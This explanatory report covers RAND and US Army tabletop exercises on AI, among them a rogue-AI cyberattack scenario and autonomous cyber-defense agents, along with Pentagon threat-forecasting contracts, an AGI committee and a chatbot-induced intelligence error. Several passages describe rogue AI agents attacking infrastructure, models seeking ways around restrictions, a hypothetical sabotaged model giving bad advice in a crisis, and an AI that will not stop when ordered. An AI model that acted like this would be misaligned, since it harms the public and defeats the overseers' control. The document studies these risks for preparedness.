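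In every run, at least some players argued that the United States would need its own AI to defend against such attacks, and wanted a plan to keep developing it during the crisis. That could conflict with the plan to isolate data centers, since developers would need working data centers to run the defensive AI.

### Where the four runs differed

Smith and colleagues report the differences between groups mostly by counting how many raised each subject. All four discussed attribution, selective shutdowns and cooperation with China. Two discussed public reactions, two discussed the drawbacks of shutdown switches, and only one discussed secure communications. The report does not connect these differences to who took part, so readers cannot tell whether the group with many government staff was more cautious than the one with many junior analysts.

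A group that did not mention a problem had not necessarily rejected it. In a two-hour session with 11 to 14 players, each person could speak for an average of about nine to 11 minutes, less any time taken by briefings. The group that thought of compromised telephones may have been more perceptive than the others, or it may just have happened to discuss a related subject.

### What the players found missing

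The players' most urgent request was for a way to analyze AI systems and cyberattacks quickly. They wanted the government to be able to capture a copy of a hostile agent, study it, work out where it came from and devise countermeasures. They were not sure who could do this, since most of the expertise is in private companies. Some suggested a government team, and others suggested an arrangement with AI laboratories that officials could activate at short notice. Investigators would also depend on the owners of the affected networks for information.

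They also wanted infrastructure that could survive the loss of its normal controls, with secure communications and backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. Their other priority was a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised machines. They thought the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry it out. Some asked for rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks, and for research into what might motivate such an AI and how to communicate with it.

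These proposals came from the players and are not formal RAND recommendations. Smith and colleagues describe them as possible areas for investment and research, and do not rank them by cost or test whether they would have changed the outcome. Notetakers recorded both explicit proposals and needs that a discussion seemed to imply. RAND analysts later decided which points had mattered most, so the list also reflects the analysts' interpretation.

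Much of this preparation would be useful even without a rogue AI. In the Inverted Rook scenario described in the video, China is the attacker, but RAND reports some of the same problems. Officials may not know at first who is responsible or whether the disruptions are connected, and they lack plans linking local responders to the federal government. Backups are therefore worth having even if a rogue AI attack on this scale is very unlikely. The case for a dedicated back channel on rogue AI, or for studying a rogue agent's motives, depends much more on how plausible one finds the scenario.

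Smith and colleagues call their results an initial view and plan to run the scenario again with some of the missing capabilities in place. In one version, players might be able to attribute the attack quickly, and in another they might have better-protected infrastructure or a finished response plan to criticize. These versions would improve on the 2025 exercises by testing how much such capabilities help. For example, if groups that learned the culprit's identity on the first day still wanted to confront China, better attribution would be worth less than the 2025 players believed.

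RAND has since held many more exercises and has now run hundreds of simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games* page. Its *Infinite Potential* report on loss of control combines observations from 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026, which used five other scenarios, including Cyber Surprise. These games provide evidence about a wider range of situations, but they don't show whether another four groups would respond to the Los Angeles attack in the same way.

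### How a short account changes the exercise

Even RAND's own public summary alters the exercise slightly. On the institute's website, Smith and colleagues say the players had to recommend a response to "a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents". That is accurate for the second turn, but in the first, which took up half of each session, the players did not know whether a rogue AI or a foreign government had attacked them. Their most useful discussions came from that uncertainty. A reader who sees only the summary would think RAND had asked officials how to fight a rogue AI.

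Press coverage has also given a different impression of the series' format. The headline of the newsletter article about Cyber Surprise calls the exercise "wargaming", though every player took the role of an American official and the organizers decided what China did. The players' readiness to escalate is still informative, but China's behavior in the exercise is not evidence of how Chinese leaders would act.

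### When a foreign state exploits anger about AI

In another scenario from the series, AI is mainly a source of public anger and a target for attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on the Societal Warfare games (2026) covers seven two-hour sessions held between June 2025 and April 2026. RAND funded them from its own resources, including unrestricted gifts and investment income. Participants again played the Principals Committee, this time including law students as well as former federal officials, academics and RAND researchers.

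In the scenario, China runs an influence campaign in the United States that plays on resentment over jobs lost to AI and fears about AI safety. The campaign later escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players had trouble telling genuine protest from foreign manipulation and struggled to decide on a response in time. A hasty committee might miss China's involvement or treat Americans with real grievances as foreign agents, whereas in Robot Insurgency it might blame China for something that software had done by itself.

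State and local officials would probably face the unrest first, possibly without clear information from Washington or a good understanding of the systems under attack. The players also doubted that ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber measures would work fast enough. Unlike the paper by Smith and colleagues, Societal Warfare makes formal recommendations, including faster attribution, clearer leadership when a campaign crosses state lines, joint responses with allies, and retraining for workers whose jobs are at risk.

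RAND also reports that the players found hostile messages succeeded because the audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the exercise could not test it. The players were acting as cabinet members, no members of the public took part, and the designers had already decided that the campaign would lead to unrest. To test it, researchers would need to show such messages to people with different levels of trust and measure their reactions.

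## The Army's 2026 exercise on AI-driven cyberattack

On 27 April 2026, the US Army brought executives from 14 technology companies to the Pentagon to discuss a hypothetical cyberattack too fast for people to stop. A hostile country directed the attack in this scenario, whereas nobody controlled the AI agents in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. The Army also asked a narrower question than RAND did, namely how much an AI that defends military networks should do without human approval.

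### A half-day at the Pentagon

The Office of the Principal Cyber Advisor hosted the Army's half-day AI Table Top Exercise 2.0, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber advisor, advises the secretary of the Army on cyber matters. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an outside organization, designed and moderated the exercise. The military partners were Army Cyber Command, the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, and US Cyber Command, which draws on all the services.

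Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* named 12 of the 14 companies: Amazon Web Services, Booz Allen Hamilton, CrowdStrike, Darktrace, Google, Mattermost Federal, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, Veria Labs and Wiz. The other two asked officials not to name them.

Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* gives the scenario's date as 2027. A crisis in the Indo-Pacific has grown into a cyber war against US military networks. The enemy's AI attacks repeatedly and adapts each attack to the Army's defenses, arguably too fast for a human defender to keep up. In its release, the Army calls the enemy only "an adversary". Participants also had to deal with the Army's networks as they are, including their old systems, mismatched equipment and uneven upgrades. A defensive tool that works well on new computers may be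 unable to control a server older than the tool.

Breaking Defense called the event a wargame, but described something closer to a seminar. Each executive suggested how to handle the crisis, and military officers and officials then asked questions. The exercise did not simulate the attacks move by move, so it could not show whether any company's product would have stopped them.

### The exercise in September 2025

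Army Secretary Dan Driscoll hosted the first exercise in the series in September 2025, with about 15 chief executives, according to the Army. Federal News Network's *Army’s Project ARIA seeks to accelerate AI adoption across the force* (2026) puts the number of companies at about 20. The scenarios were classified, but David Fitzgerald, the deputy under secretary of the Army, said they were generally about making decisions faster and reducing the mental load on soldiers in a large war, including where communications are slow or the enemy has blocked them.

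That exercise led to Project ARIA, which has three parts: a shared library of AI models for soldiers in the field, tools to automate the Army's budgeting, and a digital replica of its supply operations. Fitzgerald said that in one early result, an AI tool took a few minutes to gather information about Army activities and spending at a site in Africa, which had taken three staff about two weeks. The results were very similar, and he thought the AI's were probably slightly more accurate.

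The second exercise reused an earlier format because the Army had found that describing a problem to a room of executives led to projects. In *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*, an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and technology, Pugh said his office "replicated that specifically for cyber".

### The cost of waiting for approval

Pugh told reporters that the Army was already very good at using AI to detect intrusions but lacked agents that could also stop them. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said that telling staff to "patch faster" was unrealistic because enemy agents could find and attack weaknesses faster than people could repair them.

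Suppose an intruder's software starts on one computer and the number of infected computers doubles every two minutes. If an analyst approves a response after 10 minutes, 32 computers are infected, and after 20 minutes, 1,024 are. A defensive agent that acted within two minutes would face only one or two. Alerts may also pile up. If 20 arrive together and the analyst takes three minutes to check each one, the last waits for almost an hour.

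According to Axios, the group discussed which processes the Army could eventually automate fully. Eubank said that if AI only helps people do their existing work, "we're going to be more behind than we believe." The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not determine how much to automate, because its 2023 text excludes cyberspace capabilities.

### The risk continuum

Pugh asked, "Should the degree of human involvement vary based on the situation we're in?" He suggested that the Army might accept more risk during a barrage of wartime cyberattacks than in peacetime. Eubank told reporters that his command's biggest lesson was that it had to decide how much risk to accept from agents. He said he had told his staff to work out what a "risk acceptance continuum" would look like.

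The steps below illustrate what such a continuum might look like. They are not Army policy, although the Army has since asked companies for software that can block traffic and disconnect individual computers. In this example, a computer at a base in the Pacific begins sending large files to an unfamiliar address at three in the morning.

| What the AI does | What a person does | Cost if nothing was wrong |
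|---|---|---|
| Sends an alert | Investigates and decides | A few minutes of an analyst's time |
| Recommends disconnecting the computer | Approves or refuses | Little, unless the person approves without checking |
| Blocks the outside address for an hour | Can lift the block | A contractor misses a delivery of data |
| Disconnects the computer | Can reconnect it | One office stops work |
| Disconnects the whole base network | Finds out afterward | The base loses email, supply records and perhaps radar data |

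A person is in the loop, making the decisions, when the AI only alerts or recommends, and on the loop, supervising, when it blocks an address or disconnects a computer. If the AI cuts off the whole base on its own, people find out only when their screens stop working. Under a continuum of autonomy, the Army might allow only alerts and recommendations in peacetime and permit more drastic steps during a war.

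The case for giving AI agents more freedom in a war is that waiting for a person to check a computer may do more damage in a fast attack, so an agent can act when it is less sure. Suppose that disconnecting a healthy computer does 4 units of damage, while leaving an infected one connected until a person can check it does 1 unit. If *p* is the probability that the computer is infected, the expected damage is 4 × (1 − *p*) from acting at once and *p* from waiting. Acting at once is better only if *p* is above 80 percent. In a fast wartime attack, waiting might do 16 units of damage instead of 1, and the threshold would fall to 20 percent.

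But the computer might pass radar data to an air defense battery. Wrongly disconnecting it during a war could do 64 units of damage, which would put the threshold back at 80 percent. War makes delay more harmful, but it can do the same to mistakes. A policy with one setting for peace and another for war would not reflect this, so a sensible continuum would also have to account for what each computer does.

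Someone would also have to decide when the wartime rules take effect. In the Army's scenario the crisis had already become a cyber war, but real intrusions can go on for months without a war. If a commander can relax the rules whenever attacks look serious, agents may operate under the wartime rules while both governments still hope to avoid fighting.

### How an automatic defense could do harm

Army officials have acknowledged some of the dangers. In DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, Wayne Sok, a product manager for the Army's defensive cyber programs, said that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed." An agent with permission to disconnect computers would be useful to an intruder who took it over. In EIN Presswire's *LANPAC 2026* (2026), Maj. Gen. Denise McPhail, who commands the organization that runs the Army's networks,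 warned against over-reliance on AI.

False alarms are another danger, and the Army wants its new software to tell them from real threats. The Army already has a detection system, Panoptic Junction. FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) reported that the prototype detected malicious activity with 87 percent success, and Pugh put the rate at roughly 90 percent in October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. Neither figure measures how often the system flags harmless activity, which matters more once software acts on the alarms.

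Suppose a network records 100,000 events a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector that catches 90 percent of the malicious events and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones will raise 90 true alarms and 999 false ones. Only about one alarm in 12 would be real, so an agent that disconnected a computer after every alarm would disrupt the Army's own network, mostly in response to harmless events. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.01 percent of harmless events, it would raise about 10 false alarms, and nine in 10 alarms would be real. An enemy who understood the system could also fake the signs of an intrusion to make the Army disconnect its own computers.

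An adversary could also misread an automatic defense, leading to inadvertent escalation. This is analysis, not something officials reported from the exercise. If several American bases disconnected from outside networks within a minute, Chinese officers might think the United States was preparing to attack, since a force about to strike would have reasons to close its networks. US commanders might not yet know about the disconnection, let alone be able to explain it.

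Deception carries a similar risk. Axios reported that the exercise explored ways to lure and manipulate enemy agents, and Pugh has since described false targets that would draw attackers away from the Army's most valuable systems. A false server needs believable documents. If these included an invented plan for a strike, the enemy's agents might steal it and enemy generals might believe it.

The adversary would also have trouble knowing which American agents were defensive. Officials told Axios that the exercise was about securing networks, not offensive use. But Army Cyber Command is also seeking agents that could enter enemy networks, copy themselves and then erase themselves, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), which cites The Intercept's reporting. It is not known whether that program has produced a working tool.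 A government that knew of the program would have less reason to believe that an unfamiliar American agent was purely defensive.

These risks are probably smaller than those of autonomous missiles. Disconnecting one's own computer damages nothing the other side owns and is usually reversible. A slow defense might be worse, because a commander who is losing contact with his forces may feel he has to strike while he still can. A defensive agent that kept his network running would give him time to think. The strongest worry about escalation therefore concerns agents that reach beyond the Army's own network or cut off the systems leaders need to talk to each other.

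### What the Army did next

Eubank said he left the exercise with 19 points to work on, none of which was a product. They concerned the workforce, the structure of the organization, and technology. The Army has not published the list. It planned to try promising tools within 30 to 90 days, and Breaking Defense reported that two cyber defense units would test some of them.

Pugh's office narrowed about 20 ideas from the exercise to three projects. One would develop the deceptive agents, and another would use AI to test the Army's networks for weaknesses. The third, Project Griffin, is the most relevant to the risk continuum. Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* reproduced much of the Army's request to companies. The request describes Griffin as part of the tabletop program. The software would collect security alerts, determine which are genuine, and then block traffic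 or disconnect computers on the Army's part of the military network. It would also record everything it did.

The Army asked for software controls that resemble a continuum. According to DefenseScoop, administrators must be able to set the confidence levels at which the system takes each kind of action, and must have an "undo" function and a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions at the higher levels within seconds. These requirements are sensible, but a kill switch cannot recall a completed action, and undoing a disconnection an hour later does not recover the lost time.

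The request was open for about a week and drew 108 submissions. In mid-October the Army chose Amazon Web Services, which had taken part in the exercise, and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. This was nearly six months after the exercise, so at least this project took longer to start than the Army had hoped.

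Army Cyber Command has meanwhile built its own agents. In April, it set up a small group, Task Force Lexington, to train agents for particular jobs in cyber operations. In August, Eubank said that people, not agents, were still responsible for all the risk (*DefenseScoop's Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*). A board within the command decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*).

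In October Eubank said that all the agents' work had a human in the loop, but he may have been using the phrase loosely. Ceder reports that each team of agents checked in with its human team daily, which is not the same as humans approving each action. Eubank's August description of people as "in and on the loop", quoted in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026), may be more accurate.

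Griffin could go further. Pugh said it was meant to respond autonomously within limits set by a human operator, or to respond together with the operator, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He has also acknowledged that autonomous agents raise unsettled policy and legal questions. In mid-October the Army was still working out which actions it would allow agents to take, and Eubank thought the main question would be whether people were ready to let them act.

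### Buyers and sellers in one room

The organizers had a preferred answer. The Army's release describes the exercise as an effort to speed up the adoption of AI agents for cyber defense, and many of the participants sell such systems or the computing services that run them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had held a Pentagon cloud computing contract since 2022 (Lopez, *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*, 2022). In the week of the exercise, Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) described vendors racing to win Pentagon contracts.

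The executives came from 14 companies that stood to gain from automation, and the exercise gave them a scenario in which people were too slow, so they were likely to call for more automation. Their conclusion may still be right, but their agreement adds little to the case for it.

The Army invited the executives because it believed industry already had much of what it needed. Pugh said the Army did not have time for long acquisition programs and could adapt existing products instead of starting from scratch. Eubank added that many of the executives had struggled with the same problems. This is a good reason to consult them, since large technology companies defend huge networks of their own and know things about automatic defense that a general may not. The companies came to this exercise to give advice, unlike in the threat exercises that some Pentagon contracts require AI companies to join.

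There are also some signs that the Army did not accept the companies' pitches uncritically. Eubank's command has "purposely" avoided the most advanced commercial models for its own agents, partly because of their cost, and Sok warned companies against pilots that look good but become expensive later. A fairer test of the executives' advice would be to run the same attacks against a replica of an Army network, once with human approval and once without. Testers could then count how many computers were infected and how many healthy ones the software disconnected. McPhail has suggested a digital replica of the Army's network for finding outages and other problems, and it might also work for this test.

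### From cyber defense to "AI doom"

Some coverage gave the exercise a much larger purpose. The headline of *Συναγερμός στις ΗΠΑ* ("Alarm in the US"), an article on the Greek news site Newsbeast, described the Pentagon as enlisting the technology giants to prevent possible destruction by AI. The article itself mostly retold Axios' report on cyber defense. It mentioned the hypothetical crisis, the automation of network defenses and the traps for enemy agents, but no scenario in which AI causes a general catastrophe.

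The alarm had some basis. Axios connected the exercise to worries in Washington about new AI models with advanced cyber abilities, and Eubank said that developments he had expected in 12 to 18 months had already arrived. But the danger in the scenario was a foreign military using AI against Army networks. After the Pentagon met with the companies, officials were considering how much more freedom to give AI, although the Greek headline might suggest that the meeting was about ways to restrain it. Pugh was still arguing for more freedom in October, when he told a conference, "We can't shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears."

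## Written scenarios and contracted threat exercises in the Defense Department

As part of the Defense Department's work on how AI could go wrong, officers and civilian specialists write stories about future attacks. These stories are public but have had little visible effect. Since July 2025, contracts have also required four AI companies to help the department think up threats. The exercises under these contracts could matter more than the stories, but it is not clear that any has taken place.

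### How a threatcasting workshop works

The Army Cyber Institute, which took part in the Army's April exercise, runs threatcasting workshops with Arizona State University. The futurist Brian David Johnson directs a threatcasting laboratory there. A workshop begins with a question about threats roughly ten years away, such as how an enemy might use AI as a weapon. Specialists brief the participants on their fields, which can include computing, economics and culture. Small groups then pick out the points that seem important and write down what each might lead to.

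Next, each group invents a person in a particular place and describes what the threat does to that person. A specific case, such as a nurse whose hospital's delivery robots have stopped, is easier to argue about than "disruption to medical logistics". The group also looks at the story from the attacker's side to work out what the attacker had to build, buy or learn beforehand.

The group then works backward from the attack to the present. It lists "gates", points where the defenders could act to prevent or limit the attack, and "flags", signs outside the defenders' control that such a future is getting closer. It also proposes steps for the years in between. After the workshop, analysts compare the stories from all the groups and write a report on the threats and remedies that recur.

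When several groups describe the same threat, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they have heard the same briefings. If 12 of 15 groups write about an enemy corrupting an AI's training data, the threat may be serious, or a persuasive speaker on that subject may have influenced them.

### A fighter that flies itself to the enemy

The novel *2034* (2021), by Elliot Ackerman and the retired admiral James Stavridis, contains a well-known scenario in which a weapon turns against its owner. The story is convenient for trying out threatcasting, though it did not come from a threatcasting workshop.

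Early in the novel, Iran remotely takes control of an F-35 fighter that a Marine pilot is flying near the country and lands it at an Iranian base with him still aboard. Meanwhile, China cuts the communications of American warships in the South China Sea and attacks them. The crisis grows into a war in which the United States and China use nuclear weapons on each other's cities.

A threatcasting group would start with the pilot in the cockpit and ask what Iran needed to do beforehand. Iran would have needed a way into the aircraft's software, perhaps through a supplier or a radio link, and a way to send commands during the flight. One gate would be a check of every connection to the flight controls. Another might be a switch that returns control to the pilot. Because an F-35 cannot fly without its computers, the switch would have to rely on a separate backup computer that the attacker had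 not reached, like the one Steve Wright described for drones. A possible flag would be researchers showing that they could take over a civilian aircraft in the same way.

The Americans in the novel choose a cruder remedy and remove the vulnerable electronics from older fighters. This keeps intruders out, but the pilots lose the functions those electronics provided.

These scenarios are useful for finding questions to ask engineers. Ackerman and Stavridis invented Iran's ability to hijack an F-35, so their scenario isn't evidence that anyone could do it.

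### Fiction for the services

The armed services have also sponsored fiction. In 2016, the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory published *Science Fiction Futures*, three stories about the world marines might face between 2030 and 2045. Service members wrote them with help from professional authors. The Army Cyber Institute has turned ideas from threatcasting into short graphic novels for soldiers, who are probably more likely to read a comic than a technical report.

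It is hard to name a weapon, rule or budget known to have changed because of written scenarios or contracted threat exercises. The Pentagon named a program for unmanned ships Ghost Fleet Overlord a few years after P. W. Singer and August Cole published *Ghost Fleet*, a novel popular with officers about a war with China. The name may not come from the novel, since "ghost fleet" is also an old nickname for ships held in reserve. Even if it does, that would not show that the novel affected the ships' design.

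The stories may influence decisions in ways that are hard to trace. An officer who reads about a hijacked aircraft may ask a better question at a procurement meeting five years later without remembering why. Better evidence of influence would be a requirement document that cites a story, or a test that engineers ran because of one.

### What the AI companies agreed to do

In the newer work, AI companies are the specialists. On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The announcement was about using AI agents in the department's work and did not mention exercises.

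The Intercept published more of the terms in September 2026, in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. It had sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The companies were to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

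The contracts also call for the companies to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". Threat ideation means thinking up possible threats, as threatcasting groups do. The stated purpose is to help the department understand risks that might come with "subsequent near-term frontier AI models or features", so that it can reduce them and avoid "strategic surprise". Frontier models are the most capable available.

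The Intercept interprets this as requiring the companies to predict the dangers of their own products. The contract language it quotes is slightly broader, since "frontier AI models" could include models from a competitor or a Chinese laboratory. A session might therefore involve an American model that disobeys its operators, an enemy that uses a new model to plan attacks, or a model that gives unreliable answers about fuel supplies. Only the first would involve errant AI of the kind in Hamilton's drone scenario or RAND's rogue agents exercise.

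A separate passage calls for engineers and policy experts from all four companies to conduct tabletop exercises with the Pentagon. For either kind of exercise, the quoted passages include no scenario, number of sessions, list of participants or requirement to write an after-action report.

The companies and the department are supposed to share information with each other. The companies may receive briefings on military missions and threats, data for testing models on military tasks, and the department's plans for adopting AI. They comment on the department's AI strategies and brief it on their models' performance and likely trends. Google is also to report on how adversaries use AI. Sharing this information could make an exercise much more realistic. For instance, a company's engineers may know that a new model tends to look for ways around restrictions, and officers know on which military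 network it could do the most harm.

### Whether the exercises have happened

There is no known public account of any session held under these clauses. OpenAI and Google are both listed as participants in the Army's April tabletop exercise, but nothing links their attendance to these contracts. Axios reported in October 2026 that AI companies also hold their own contingency exercises, which are separate from any held under the contracts.

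The companies could have held every session they promised without leaving a public record, and an exercise based on classified briefings would normally stay secret. But a contract shows only what the parties agreed to do. An invoice, an agenda or a participant's account would be much better evidence that the sessions took place.

As the project grew, later versions of the contracts added new items for the companies to deliver. These may or may not include more exercises, because the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. A 27 February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received about Google's and xAI's equivalent agreements, though it was still waiting for more records.

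Anthropic's case is especially unclear. The company refused to sign a follow-up agreement for classified networks unless the agreement prohibited domestic spying and autonomous weapons. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" and banned government use of its services. A federal judge overturned the decision in August. Anthropic had about eight months before the ban to hold the exercises it had promised. It did not answer The Intercept's questions about its contract.

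Another dispute, over whether a released OpenAI contract was final, shows why such documents need to be read with care. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that one version of the contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would seldom decline a military request. OpenAI and the Pentagon said this version was a draft and that the final agreement did not include the phrase. But the records request covered only final documents, and none of those released was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told Biddle hours later to disregard the confirmation.

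OpenAI's denial concerned the wording about refusals, not the exercises. The exercise clauses are also better supported because they appear in the agreements with all four companies, so the evidence for them does not depend on one disputed document.

The Pentagon office that awarded the contracts became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. According to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), existing programs and partnerships continue, so the new name is no reason to think the exercise requirements have lapsed. The executive order behind the change defines "Super Intelligence" as the same technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so the name doesn't mean that the office has started preparing for an AI smarter than people.

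### Who should forecast the risks

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the companies should not be the ones doing this work. She told The Intercept that they have so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and have favored risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race and "speculative 'existential' risks". She sees a conflict of interest in asking companies to report the dangers of their own products, and would prefer that the public rely on independent assessments.

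The objection about an arms race is strong. A company that predicts a rapid Chinese advance also gives the Pentagon a reason to buy more from American companies. The executives at the Army's cyber exercise had a similar interest in concluding that people were too slow. Forecasts of catastrophe are less obviously good for sales, since a customer who believed them might buy less. But Khlaaf argues that such forecasts can also make a product sound more powerful than it is and draw attention away from ordinary failures.

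She also points to recent tests in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' networks, and questions whether the developers are fit to help design safeguards. The incidents are a reason to doubt the companies' controls, but also a reason for involving them, because their engineers have seen the failures in detail and know about models the public has not seen. An exercise could use that knowledge without letting the companies decide which risks matter most. For example, engineers could supply the technical facts while independent researchers wrote the scenario and tested the same models.

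### A committee on AI that does not exist yet

Congress has given the Pentagon's own leaders a broader forecasting task. Section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, ordered the defense secretary to establish an AI futures steering committee by 1 April 2026. The text is reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported on the plan while it was still in a bill. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to lead the committee, and most other members are the services' second-ranking officers or under secretaries.

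The committee must write a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including any that approach or achieve AGI. It must also examine which technologies could lead to AGI, what adversaries might do with advanced AI, and how the United States could defend itself.

Some of the committee's duties are closely related to the subject of the exercises. It must assess how advanced AI could affect commanders, including whether people would be able to override the AI. It must also propose safeguards that keep "appropriate human decision making" in place "to the extent practical". That qualification is broad enough that an official in the Army's 2027 cyber scenario could argue that asking a person to approve each response was no longer practical.

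The law doesn't require the committee to hold a wargame or write scenarios, so it could base its analysis entirely on briefings and staff papers. Still, an exercise would suit some of the questions, such as what a commander would do if an AI didn't stop when ordered to. RAND has already built games about AGI that the committee could use.

In a March letter to Hegseth, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana wanted the committee to investigate what sabotage of frontier models might look like, according to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026). A threatcasting group could build a scenario on that question, perhaps one in which a model works normally until a crisis with China and then gives commanders bad advice.

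### What the committee has produced

The committee must meet at least once every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The report may have a classified annex, but the deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part. The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027.

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, found no public material as of 30 June showing that the Pentagon had met the April deadline or that the committee had held a meeting. It adds that the law doesn't require the department to announce either one, so the lack of public material doesn't prove that the Pentagon missed the deadline. No findings from the committee are known to be public, and its report is not yet due.

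The timetable leaves little room for serious study. A committee that first met in April 2026 and then followed the minimum schedule would meet four times before the report, in April, July, October and January. If it started in June, it would meet only three times. Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget, and Basumallik and colleagues think its busy members may send subordinates who can draft a report but cannot settle disagreements between offices. They also note that similar committees have helped the department make progress on software and autonomous systems, so the format could work. Banks asked for a staff briefing within 60 days, and Basumallik and colleagues see such attention from Congress as a way to keep the committee working.

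The Pentagon's leaders may also be less interested in warnings than Congress is. In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its makers intend. Someone who agrees with him could still want exercises to find out which imperfections are tolerable.

The same law also requires the department to assess AI that it already uses, which could provide better evidence than any forecast. A Pentagon team has until June 2027 to design a standard way of assessing AI models, and the department must assess its major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and that systems used only for research or testing are exempt. The requirement could therefore miss a very powerful agent used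 by 40 cyber specialists, even though it might be exactly the kind of system that planners of a threat exercise would worry about.

### A rival study of future war

Another study may compete with the steering committee's report. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth ordered Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future battlefields and the weapons US forces may need. MeriTalk's *Watchdogs Sue Pentagon to Halt Project Meridian Until Legal Compliance* gives the project's deadline as 28 January 2027, three days before the committee's. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Palmer Luckey of Anduril and former House speaker Newt Gingrich co-direct the project, and the research center MITRE is running it.

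The published descriptions of Meridian include predictions about technology and proposals for developing, testing and fielding weapons, but not a wargame or a scenario in which AI fails. The known facts don't support a claim that Meridian has "simulated" an AI disaster, though a study of future weapons could reasonably be expected to discuss autonomy.

Three watchdog groups sued on 2 November to stop the study until it complies with the law on federal advisory committees. They say the panel has met at least twice without the required public notices or records, and many of its members have a financial interest in its recommendations. The second claim resembles Khlaaf's objection to the company forecasts. The groups have also asked the court to order the Pentagon to release the project's records, which would show whether the panel considered what happens when its proposed weapons go wrong.

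## Real military incidents set against the scenarios

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst had relied on a chatbot's wrong answer about its cargo. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) broke the story on CNN on 18 September. People made every decision between the first question and the takeoff of military aircraft. The AI controlled no weapon and did not disobey any instructions. The case therefore counts against the view that a human in the loop is protection enough.

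### From a question to aircraft in the air

The intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about it. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, a detailed summary of CNN's article, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals). It wrongly identified the cargo as components of a nuclear weapons program.

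The analyst then used AI again, this time to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and distributed it. The Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), which followed CNN's wording closely, describes this as the kind of document that military officials trust. The format probably caused much of the harm, because an officer who reads a chatbot's reply on a screen knows where it came from, but the same claim under the usual headings looks like an analyst's considered judgment.

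Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and to separate evidence from assumptions. An analyst who followed it here would have had to write that the identification of the cargo came from a chatbot, and a reader might then have asked for better evidence.

Commanders planned to intercept the ship. Armed service members were preparing to board it, and military planes were in the air, when officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that an AI chatbot had helped produce the report and had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation.

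People had missed earlier chances to catch the error. The analyst could have compared the answer with the manifest, or asked a weapons specialist whether the goods had any use in a nuclear program. The officers who received the report could have asked how the analyst knew what was on board. The last check worked because officials looked into how the analyst had produced the report. Asking other recipients whether they believed it would have been useless, since they had all read the same document.

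A widely circulated claim can seem confirmed when it isn't. If two commands each repeat the same chatbot answer in their own summaries, a planner may count the summaries as two sources. No account suggests that this happened with the Chinese ship, but the possibility is a good reason to trace an important claim to its origin before acting on it.

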